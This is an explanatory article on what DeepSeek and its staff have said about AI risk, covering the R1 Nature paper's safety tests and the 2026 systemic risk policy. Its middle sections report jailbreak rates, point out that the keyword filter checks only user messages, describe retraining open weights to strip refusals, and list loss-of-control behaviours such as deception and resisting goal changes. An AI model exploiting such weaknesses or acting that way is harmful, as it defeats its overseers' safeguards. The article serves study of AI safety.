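# DeepSeek's public statements on AI risk and safety, including those of Chen Deli

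## DeepSeek and what its researchers have said about AI risk

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and according to AFP's *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026), it began as a side project of his hedge fund, which had access to a stock of Nvidia's AI chips. The company trains large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and lets anyone download them. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, in January 2025. R1, which was cheap and competed with the best American models, made DeepSeek famous within days. The company released V4 Pro in April 2026, an update labelled V4 Pro 0813 in August, and V4.1 in September.

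DeepSeek has said very little in person. Reuters counted one public appearance between January and November 2025, a televised meeting in February between Liang, other entrepreneurs and President Xi Jinping. The company skipped the big Chinese technology conferences. It has said more in writing. It signed an industry pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, in December 2024 and published a risk evaluation of R1 in *Nature* in 2025. On 3 December 2026 it released a policy on "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from advanced models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. But most of what the public has heard about AI's dangers from people at DeepSeek came from two employees, and for both it matters whether they were speaking for the company.

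### The model and the filter around it

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training so that the model gives useful replies to text. Companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so they are called *open-weight* models. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, train it further, and pass it on. DeepSeek cannot see how people use these copies or recall them if a fault turns up later.

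Developers can put safeguards inside the model or around it. To build them into the model, developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get past that training, often by wrapping the request in a story or a role-play. If the weights are open, an attacker can bypass the training more directly by retraining the model on examples where it complies.

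Anyone who runs a model as an online service can add a filter that checks what users type and what the model writes, and blocks some of it. DeepSeek calls its filter a *risk control system*. It covers DeepSeek's app and website but is not included with the downloadable weights.

*Red-teaming* means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. A red-team result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these layers the testers attacked. A service can pass a test because its filter blocked the harmful answers, even though the same model gives those answers when someone downloads it and runs it on a private machine. For a company that publishes its weights, the result for the downloaded model is the relevant one in most of the worst cases.

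### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

Chen Deli is a senior researcher at DeepSeek. Until November 2025 outsiders knew him, if at all, for his social media posts. Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* quotes one from that January, in which he was "beyond words right now" at DeepSeek's benchmark ranking. On 7 November 2025 he spoke at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises in the town of Wuzhen. (TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* puts the panel on Thursday, which would be the 6th.) He represented DeepSeek alongside the heads of five other companies: the robot makers Unitree and DEEP Robotics, the brain-computer interface company BrainCo, the spatial intelligence company ManyCore Tech, and the video game studio Game Science. Chinese media call the six firms the "six little dragons".

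Most English-speaking readers learned of his remarks from a Reuters report by Liam Mo and Brenda Goh, which TechCentral and RTHK both carried, RTHK under the title *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). When asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress, Chen said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but viewed its possible impact on society "negatively". He said AI would be a great help to people in the short term, but in five to ten years people could start losing their jobs to it. In the next ten to twenty years, he said, AI could take over the remaining work, and technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender".

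Digitimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* gives a fuller version of the forecast, with three phases and a different job for companies in each. The article is a translation and draws on the *South China Morning Post* and the Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily.

| Phase | Reuters, as carried by RTHK | Digitimes |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | AI is a great aid; no number of years | 3–5 years: a "honeymoon period"; companies act as "preachers" who keep the technology open and accessible |
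| Medium term | 5–10 years: AI does some human work, with job losses | 5–10 years: AI replaces certain professions; companies act as "forewarners" |
| Long term | 10–20 years: AI takes over "the rest of work"; companies act as "defender" | 10–20 years: AI supplants most human labour, perhaps with social instability; companies act as "protectors" |

The time spans do not really conflict, but Reuters did not say how long the honeymoon would last, so someone who reads only one of the two reports may think Chen gave a different timetable. The reports differ more on how much work AI would replace. "The rest of work" would leave nobody employed, while "most" would leave many people employed. TMTPost also has "most human work", but it is weak as independent evidence because its text follows the Reuters report almost paragraph by paragraph and puts quotation marks around several things that Reuters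 had only paraphrased. "Most" is still probably the safer reading, because Digitimes also reports Chen suggesting that the AI revolution's success may be measured by whether AI can replace "most of the work done by humans".

His most concrete request was that companies act as "forewarners", a role close to a whistle-blower's. According to Digitimes, they should openly disclose which professions are likely to disappear, so that workers can retrain in time. He did not expect anyone to slow down, because "everyone is trying to profit from it". DeepSeek itself remained committed to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do about anything a person can. If profit drives companies towards an outcome that hurts workers, it is not obvious why the same companies would make good protectors once the workers have lost their bargaining power. The reports contain no answer to that,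 and no mention of a law, tax or fund that might hold the companies to the role.

Chen's remarks also contain no evidence for the forecast, such as a study or a measurement of how fast AI is taking over tasks, and they give no reason for choosing five to ten years over two or thirty. The forecast is a well-placed insider's guess and carries only that much weight.

He also kept to jobs and social order. In these accounts, he does not mention misuse by criminals or states, or loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down an AI system. He also does not mention DeepSeek's own safety testing, although the *Nature* paper with its evaluation of R1 had already been published. According to Yicai Global, the four risk areas in the company's later policy are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Chen discussed none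 of these, and the policy's list does not include unemployment.

That makes it unclear how far he was speaking for DeepSeek. He sat on the panel as its representative, and headline writers attributed his words to the company, with phrases such as "DeepSeek calls for" and "DeepSeek warns". Gizmodo's headline attributed them to "DeepSeek's Leadership", which overstated his position as a researcher. But he expressed his pessimism in the first person. His remarks are best described as a personal forecast that the company was willing to have aired in its name at an official event, not as a commitment by DeepSeek to do anything.

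### How commentators read him

Catherine Thorbecke (2025) argued in a Bloomberg column, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, that the remarks deserved attention partly because DeepSeek rarely comments publicly. The company publishes no manifestos of policy recommendations and does not send executives around the global summits. Her other reason was that a warning about AI and jobs came close to a topic that "Beijing has spent years trying to bury".

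Gizmodo's writer interpreted Chen's remarks in nearly the opposite way, arguing that an American AI billionaire who talks of catastrophe is probably engaging in hype, but that Chen sounded like "the literal party line". The writer's evidence was that Xi had called about a week earlier for a global body to govern AI and make it a "public good for the international community".

Thorbecke's reading is more convincing on content, because Xi's proposal concerned international governance and Gizmodo quotes no official who predicted that machines would take most people's work. Gizmodo has a point about the tone. A promise that companies will protect social order suits a government event, and the setting makes it unlikely that Chen thought he was defying anyone.

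Digitimes compared the speech to an open letter from the previous month, in which more than a hundred experts, including the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao, asked for a pause in the development of superintelligent systems until society agreed on the risks. The comparison overstates the similarity, since Chen thought even a slowdown was unlikely.

### Liang's paper and Liu Shengyu's essay

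There is much less evidence of Liang's own views. In October 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) pointed to a recent DeepSeek paper, co-authored by Liang, that describes the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as potentially "untrustworthy". Thorbecke used the paper to show that Chinese companies know about the problem. It was a useful counter to Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who had wondered aloud whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. But "untrustworthy" is one adjective from a paper with several authors, and it doesn't show whether Liang has in mind agents that make careless mistakes or agents that deceive their operators, or how much either worries him.

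Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a DeepSeek engineer, had meanwhile been much more forthcoming. He studied in Peking University's elite "Turing class" for computer science and joined the company in April 2025. He writes *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip, and wrote the main one for V4.1's attention mechanism, which relates each piece of a text to the others. At 00:26 on 14 September 2026, he posted an essay titled "I Have No Choice but to Bury My Talent in Yesterday" on his personal WeChat blog. The financial site Wallstreetcn reprinted it in full in an article by 龙, *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*.

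In much of the essay, Liu says goodbye to writing kernels himself. He expected AI to write them as well as he does within six months or a year, a much shorter timeline than Chen's, though it covers only this narrow kind of work. Every improvement he made to a kernel brought that day closer by speeding up the training of the next model. He expected to keep his job but lose the part he loved, becoming a "mecha pilot" who steers the agents that do the work. He also worried about students who let AI write their assignments, because an engineer with poor skills and a strong AI can fill a system with bad code several times faster than before.

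He wrote that he kept going partly for pleasure, comparing himself to a gamer breaking his own speed record. The more important reason was that stopping would change nothing, because even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still advance and replace him. He said that with everyone so set on destroying themselves, he had to join what he called a cruel arms race.

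Liu then turned to politics, saying that society might drift towards one of two extremes. In one, which he called communism, enormous productivity raises everyone's standard of living. He named the other after *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. In this society, a few technology companies hold most of the resources, a tiny minority uses the best AI, and everyone else has only weak versions. People would need the strongest AI to rise, so those without it could never get it. Liu concluded that the most advanced AI should be available to everyone, openly and cheaply. He did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide that, and said that Anthropic holding the most advanced AI would, "to put it dramatically", be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said this was why he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed.

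Foreign coverage differs on some details. 박 (2026) reported on the post for the South Korean outlet iNews24 in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, which spells Liu's name 류성위. The report counts DeepSeek among the few companies whose control he feared, but the Chinese text names no company at that point and mentions DeepSeek only as part of the remedy. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, dates the post to 13 September because it was still that day in the United States. Her translation also keeps an aside missing from the Wallstreetcn reprint, in which Liu breaks off after a sentence on the communist outcome for fear that the censors would not let more through.

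Liu's argument about the race is sound for one person, since a single kernel engineer cannot stop the industry, but if every engineer at every laboratory acts on it, the race continues because of them. Companies and governments have choices that Liu does not, and he did not discuss them. In a widely read Chinese column, *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, 字母榜 took the essay as an attack on American AI executives' calls to slow down, on the grounds that a slowdown protects the leader and is suicide for those behind. That argument is the columnist's, and the essay does not mention those calls.

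Liu's argument for openness covers who would be shut out of powerful AI, but not what a malicious person might do with it, which is the usual objection to open weights. He wondered whether AI would be able to improve itself within a few years, but he treated this as a sign of rapid progress rather than a danger. Publishing a model's weights also only narrows the gap in access he feared, because people still need chips to run it. His ideals match his employer's business model, as noted in the same column. They may be sincere, but as a DeepSeek engineer he has an interest in arguing for open and cheap AI.

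The essay passed 100,000 views and reached first place on the trending list of Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. On the evening of 15 September, Liu published a supplement saying he had meant to say goodbye to writing kernels by hand, not to stress how open DeepSeek was or how unlikeable Anthropic was. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议*, adds that Liu called the essay his personal opinion and not the position of any company he worked for. According to Zhang, DeepSeek neither spoke up for him nor asked him to remove the essay, which was still online as of 18 September. The company's silence could reflect agreement, indifference or a wish to avoid more headlines, so the essay is evidence of what one well-regarded engineer thinks and of what DeepSeek will tolerate.

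### The invitation to the Security Council

A week later, on 22 September 2026, Reuters reported from two sources that DeepSeek would brief the UN Security Council on AI risk the next day. France, which held the council's presidency that month, had called a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), relaying the Reuters report in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, writes that DeepSeek and several other Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, had been invited, and that Liang was not expected to attend. One of the sources warned that the plan could still change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had replied to Reuters. On the day of the meeting, Zhang (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that both companies were still expected, but *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security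 Council meeting* also relied on Reuters.

DeepSeek almost certainly did not brief the UN Security Council. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, names four invited speakers: the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same four. Xinhua would have had good reason to mention a Chinese company if one had spoken.

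It is unclear what happened to the invitation. Reuters' sources had described a plan, and nobody had reported that DeepSeek accepted. DeepSeek may have declined, or accepted and then withdrawn, or the organisers may have changed the programme.

No one from DeepSeek was among the speakers at the UN meeting, though the discussion bore directly on what its employees had been saying. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises Bengio's three main threats as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Liu had written at length about the second, but neither he nor Chen had addressed the other two. Bengio also disputed the belief, which both men share, that the race is inevitable. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the ambassadors, arguing that the companies had chosen it and could slow down. The Chinese speaker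 in Xinhua's account is Fu Cong, the country's ambassador to the UN, who asked for international cooperation and for equal weight on development and security.

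## The risk evaluation in DeepSeek's 2025 Nature paper

On 17 September 2025, seven weeks before Chen spoke at Wuzhen, *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, with Liang as corresponding author. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) is mostly about how DeepSeek trained the model to reason, but it also includes a short ethics and safety statement and, in the supplement, a much longer safety report. In these, DeepSeek wrote far more about the dangers of its models than Chen said at Wuzhen.

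The paper updated a preprint from January 2025. *Nature* reporter Elizabeth Gibney, whose article Scientific American reprinted as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, writes that DeepSeek's researchers added clarifications about the model's safety in response to referees' comments. She doesn't specify whether the referees asked for the whole safety report or only for improvements to it. The safety report's comparisons, at least, must be newer than the preprint, because the team collected benchmark results in April 2025 and tested R1 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February.

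In the ethics statement, which also appears in the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the team warns that a jailbreak can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable. The team adds that further training can weaken a public model's built-in protections. It rates R1 on its own as "moderate" in safety, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 with the filter as "superior". The supplement's results support the "moderate" rating only when no jailbreak is used.

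### The safeguards inside R1 and around it

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that score well. For harmful requests, the score came from a second model, which the team had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. This second model scored R1's written-out reasoning as well as its final answer. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues used the safety and helpfulness scores only in the final 400, because they found that R1 might otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

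The risk control system works in two steps. After each round of conversation, it compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in ethical and safety contexts. If a keyword matches, the system sends the question and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a long prompt that tells it to act as a content safety manager. V3 writes an analysis and lists the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. The system uses this result to decide whether to retract the exchange.

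The team published V3's full instructions, which contain eleven rules, but not the keyword list. One rule requires V3 to watch for role-play, leading questions and other tricks. Others forbid it to give advice on weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals or hacking, to encourage self-harm, or to give false medical advice. Some go well beyond what most people would call safety. Answers must comply with local policies, must not explain how to get around network restrictions, and must not predict an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months.

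The keyword step looks like the weak point because the program checks only the user's message. A request that contains none of the listed words never reaches V3, however harmful R1's reply is.

### Six public benchmarks

The team compared R1 with leading models of the time on six public sets of safety questions. These models are now old, so the scores are best treated as a record of early 2025. Scores are percentages, and higher is safer. R1's scores are those DeepSeek reported for the model with its filter, except where marked.

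| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests | Requests about illegal items, physical harm, scams, child abuse and self-harm | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| BBQ | Social bias, for example about age, religion or nationality | 96.6 | 95.1 | 97.3 | 92.1 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Prompts that Anthropic collected while red-teaming a model | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
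| XSTest | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that a cautious model may wrongly refuse | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Requests that a model should decline, in 12 categories of harm | 94.8 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 95.9 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including copyright violations | 89.3 (35.0 without filter) | 72.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| Average | | 95.0 (85.9 without filter) | 92.2 | 93.6 | 94.6 |

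R1's narrow lead on average comes entirely from HarmBench. On the other five benchmarks it averages 96.1, level with GPT-4o and behind Claude at 96.8. Only HarmBench has separate R1 scores with and without the filter. Both of R1's overall averages use the same scores for the other five benchmarks, so the table doesn't show how the filter affected results on those five. DeepSeek took the first four rows from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford, and ran Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench itself.

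The team attributed R1's weak HarmBench result to copyright, giving the example of a request for the lyrics of Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World", which R1 should have refused. This explanation seems incomplete. The team lists copyright as one of four areas in HarmBench and gives no breakdown of the failures. The filter also raised the score by 54 points, though none of its eleven rules mentions copyright. Its general rule about obeying the law may have caught many song lyrics, but it seems more likely that a fair share of the failures involved something more serious. Some of the failures were in R1's reasoning, since hiding it raised the score without the filter from 35 to 58.

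### DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. The team divided harmful content into 28 subcategories under four headings, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. A later version of GPT-4o than the one being tested graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. A safe answer had to engage with the question and point out the ethical risk. In a sample, GPT-4o's grades matched human assessors' more than 95% of the time.

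This table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, so here lower is better.

| Type of question | R1 without filter | R1 with filter | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 19.7 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 28.9 | 6.6 | 22.5 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Harmful behaviour (physical, psychological, privacy, economic) | 32.5 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
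| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| All questions | 25.2 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 9.0 | 10.7 |

The DeepSeek-AI Team called R1 without its filter "relatively unsafe" based on its answers to these direct questions, which involved no jailbreak. The team applied that label to any model with more than 20% unsafe answers, including GPT-4o. In the ethics statement, the team rated R1 without its filter as "moderate".

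The team also wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but this is true only with the filter. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

The team also translated the questions into 50 languages, using only a sample of them for less common languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. This time a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 got 74.2% of the available points without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude. R1's lowest score without the filter was 66.8%, in Vietnamese, so its safety training did not fail outright in any language, whereas V3's nearly did in Somali (50.4%). But a model that refused every question would score 80%, so the scale overstates the benefit of a filter that works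 by refusing.

### Jailbreaks with and without the filter

For the jailbreak test, the team collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to questions from its own set. The table shows R1's results as percentages of its answers. The last column is what remains after subtracting unsafe answers and refusals.

| Condition | Unsafe | Refused | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
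| Jailbreak, no filter | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Direct question, with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| Jailbreak, with filter | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |

Someone who puts 100 of these questions to a downloaded copy of R1 can expect about 25 unsafe answers. Attaching a jailbreak to each question raises the number to about 86. With DeepSeek's filter in place, the same jailbreaks produce about 4.

The filter achieves this almost entirely by refusing to answer. That is reasonable when nearly every question is an attack, but on direct questions it also blocks a few good answers, lowering the safe share from 69.2% to 64.2%. Oddly, R1 with its filter gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to direct questions. The team does not explain this. Jailbreak templates may contain more of the words on the keyword list, which would send more of those conversations to V3 for review.

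Without its filter, R1 did far worse than any other model in the comparison. Under jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 22.0% to 30.4% for GPT-4o, from 10.7% to 26.2% for Claude and from 9.0% to 12.1% for o1. The comparison is not quite even, because the other companies' results include whatever filters they use. But V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model as R1, reached only 36.4% without its filter.

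That makes the team's explanation incomplete. The team wrote that open-source models face more severe jailbreak problems because locally run copies lack a filter. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025), which summarises a *South China Morning Post* story, goes further and describes R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the most vulnerable because they are open-source. But Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbroken questions, slightly fewer than the closed GPT-4o, so something particular to R1 must account for most of its 85.9%. The way DeepSeek trained R1 to reason and its short safety training are both plausible causes, but the team ran no experiment to separate their effects.

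(The figure 85.9 is easy to misquote. It is also R1's average safety score on the public benchmarks without the filter, and its score across 50 languages with the filter. In those two places a high number is good.)

According to Scientific American, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the day the paper came out. None of those copies included the filter. The team advised developers who offer R1 as a service to build "a similar risk control system", with rules adapted to their needs. This is practical because V3 and its instructions are public, so a developer mainly has to supply a keyword list and pay to run a second large model. But the advice helps only if the developer wants a safe service. Someone who wants the explosives plan can run R1 privately without the filter.

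DeepSeek has since introduced separate approvals for the two channels. Under its December 2026 policy, a model needs one approval for the online service and another for release as open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### What DeepSeek did not test

DeepSeek wrote the in-house questions, chose the jailbreaks, drafted the marking instructions and ran the tests on its own models, which gave it many chances to make itself look good. The 85.9% is therefore more believable than the favourable results, since DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate it. Fang Liang, an expert member of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which was behind the 2024 safety pledge, told the *South China Morning Post* that the paper gave more "granular" detail on DeepSeek's testing, according to tech360.tv.

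With 1,120 questions, chance can move a rate near 10% by about two percentage points either way, so the results for R1 with its filter (8.5%), o1 (9.0%) and Claude (10.7%) do not clearly differ. The rise from 25.2% to 85.9% is far too big for chance or marking errors to explain.

The filter's 4.3% figure warrants more caution because it comes from a test using ready-made jailbreaks attached at random. The team did not report a harder test, in which an attacker who has read V3's published instructions rewrites a request until it gets through. It also did not retrain R1 to see how quickly the protections wear off, although it names that risk in the ethics statement.

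The bigger limitation is that the questions test only whether R1 will produce harmful content, and the marking counts a nasty joke and a usable bomb recipe equally, as one unsafe answer each. The team warned that R1's reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable but did not measure whether it does. A test of that would check, for instance, whether R1 helps a novice carry out a step in making a weapon, or whether it can break into a computer system by itself. Cybercrime is one of the 28 subcategories, but its questions check only whether R1 gives advice on the subject.

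The team also did not test for loss of control, such as whether R1 would deceive its operators, copy itself to another machine or resist being shut down. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* quotes the abstract of a published commentary that lists "limited safety evaluations" among the Nature paper's faults. That criticism is fair for these risks but less so for harmful content, which DeepSeek tested a good deal.

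DeepSeek may have privately examined the more serious dangers. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of "frontier risks", meaning severe risks from the most advanced models. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, and attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. tech360.tv repeats the claim but relies on the same newspaper, so it adds no independent support. The report is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the results were reassuring without knowing which models DeepSeek tested, or for what.

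Chang and Hsiao report an explanation for the secrecy from Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange. She said American companies publish risk assessments partly to help with fundraising, while Chinese companies tend to keep quiet because a company whose model looks risky has trouble winning over regulators and investors in China. DeepSeek later paid for an outside test of large-scale risks, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), whose results were made public. The test came 14 months after the *Nature* paper and covered a much newer model.

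## What DeepSeek has promised, from the 2024 pledge to the 2026 release policy

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a voluntary pledge called the AI Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the pledge. The English translation of the signatory list calls DeepSeek "Beijing DeepQuest AI", a literal rendering of its Chinese name, so a search for "DeepSeek" will not find it.

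### The 2024 pledge

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. The companies promised to:

1. appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source releases, and manage risk throughout a model's development and use;
2. have red-teaming experts test each model before its release or update;
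3. protect training data from deliberate corruption and users' data from leaks;
4. monitor the software and hardware that their AI runs on, try regularly to break into it, and prepare for incidents;
5. disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
6. study the safety of new applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

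Much of the Chinese pledge resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some of the wording identical and concluded that the Seoul text had probably directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese pledge goes further on data and infrastructure security and includes a specific line on open-source releases.

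The 2024 pledge's main omission is red lines. In Seoul, companies agreed to define risk levels their models should not cross and to plan how they would respond if a model reached one. The Chinese signatories promised baselines but no particular response. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to lift the economy.

He also describes both pledges as promising red-teaming for severe threats, which overstates the Chinese text. That text tells testers to prioritise a model's reasoning and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention weapons, and its closest reference to loss of control is a mention of "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

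The pledge has no deadlines, penalties or outside auditor, only a general statement that the companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". Still, a Chinese company might take it seriously, according to Singer, because AIIA working groups wrote recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A signatory could reasonably suspect that this pledge would also become law.

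DeepSeek released R1 a month after signing the pledge. The benchmark results in its *Nature* paper date from April 2025, so they cannot show whether the company kept its promise to test R1 before release. They do count towards its promise to tell the public about risks.

### The dispute over follow-through

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025), the association repeated the 2024 commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, they wrote, was "conspicuously absent" from this second round.

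A reader commented below the article that this was "highly misleading". The reader said the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not signed because it set out future tasks. The reader added that in July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments.

The reader's explanation for DeepSeek's missing signature, that there was nothing yet to sign, is plausible but doesn't quite fit the article. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that "some key stakeholders" were absent, which implies that others took part. Neither the article nor the reply lists who joined. On this evidence, we can't infer much from the missing signature about whether DeepSeek had lost interest in safety.

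The article does not mention the July disclosure. The reader linked to a CAICT page but did not describe anything DeepSeek had disclosed about its safety team, tests or data protection. The reply therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek reported on its commitments, but does not show that it kept them. The disclosure would also need outside checking, because it is the company's own account and is hosted by an organisation behind the pledge.

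On a page titled *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek explains the basic principles of its models and how it trains them, partly so that users can avoid the risks of improper use. This information is useful to consumers, but the page doesn't set a rule about which models are too dangerous to publish.

### The systemic risk policy

DeepSeek announced such a rule on 3 December 2026, when it published a twelve-page summary of its systemic risk policy in the transparency centre on its website. The policy includes the red lines that the 2024 pledge lacked.

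The summary may not have stayed up for long. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the file had gone from the transparency centre by 4 December, and shows screenshots of the page from both days. Guancha worked from copies that other people had saved. It gives no reason for the removal, and ChinaTechNews, writing a day later, does not mention one. DeepSeek may have been fixing a mistake or having second thoughts. The file summarises internal rules, so removing it would not necessarily change them, but outsiders can't be sure that the rules below are still in force.

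DeepSeek's stated reason for the policy is that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The company concentrates on four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** the ability to launch attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** making it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use such weapons.
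- **Harmful manipulation:** using persuasion or deception to sway large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.
- **Loss of control:** according to Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), this includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, or building other AI systems on its own.

These four areas are nearly the same as those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. DeepSeek leaves out the radiological and nuclear weapons that the code includes. The definitions are also similar. The code's entry on loss of control lists almost the same behaviours in almost the same order, and its entry on weapons lists the same steps from design to use. DeepSeek's drafters very probably worked from the European text.

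Guancha reports that DeepSeek based its red lines on a Chinese document, version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The five red lines cover the four areas, and each takes account of where a model is deployed, who might cause the harm, and which model abilities would make it possible. Concordia AI also carried out the assessment of V4 Pro 0813 that DeepSeek commissioned.

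### How DeepSeek evaluates a model

In each area, evaluators first ask what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The second question matters because a model may be capable of a behaviour without having a tendency towards it. Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own example, which distinguishes a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does tend to. The distinction is sensible for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. It is less reassuring about misuse, because someone who has downloaded a capable but well-behaved model can retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

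The answer to the third question depends on the channel, because the risk control system protects only the online service. The company therefore requires an *unguarded evaluation*, in which testers switch off the service's filters and test the model as a downloader would receive it. DeepSeek's jailbreak test of R1 showed that removing the filters can make a large difference.

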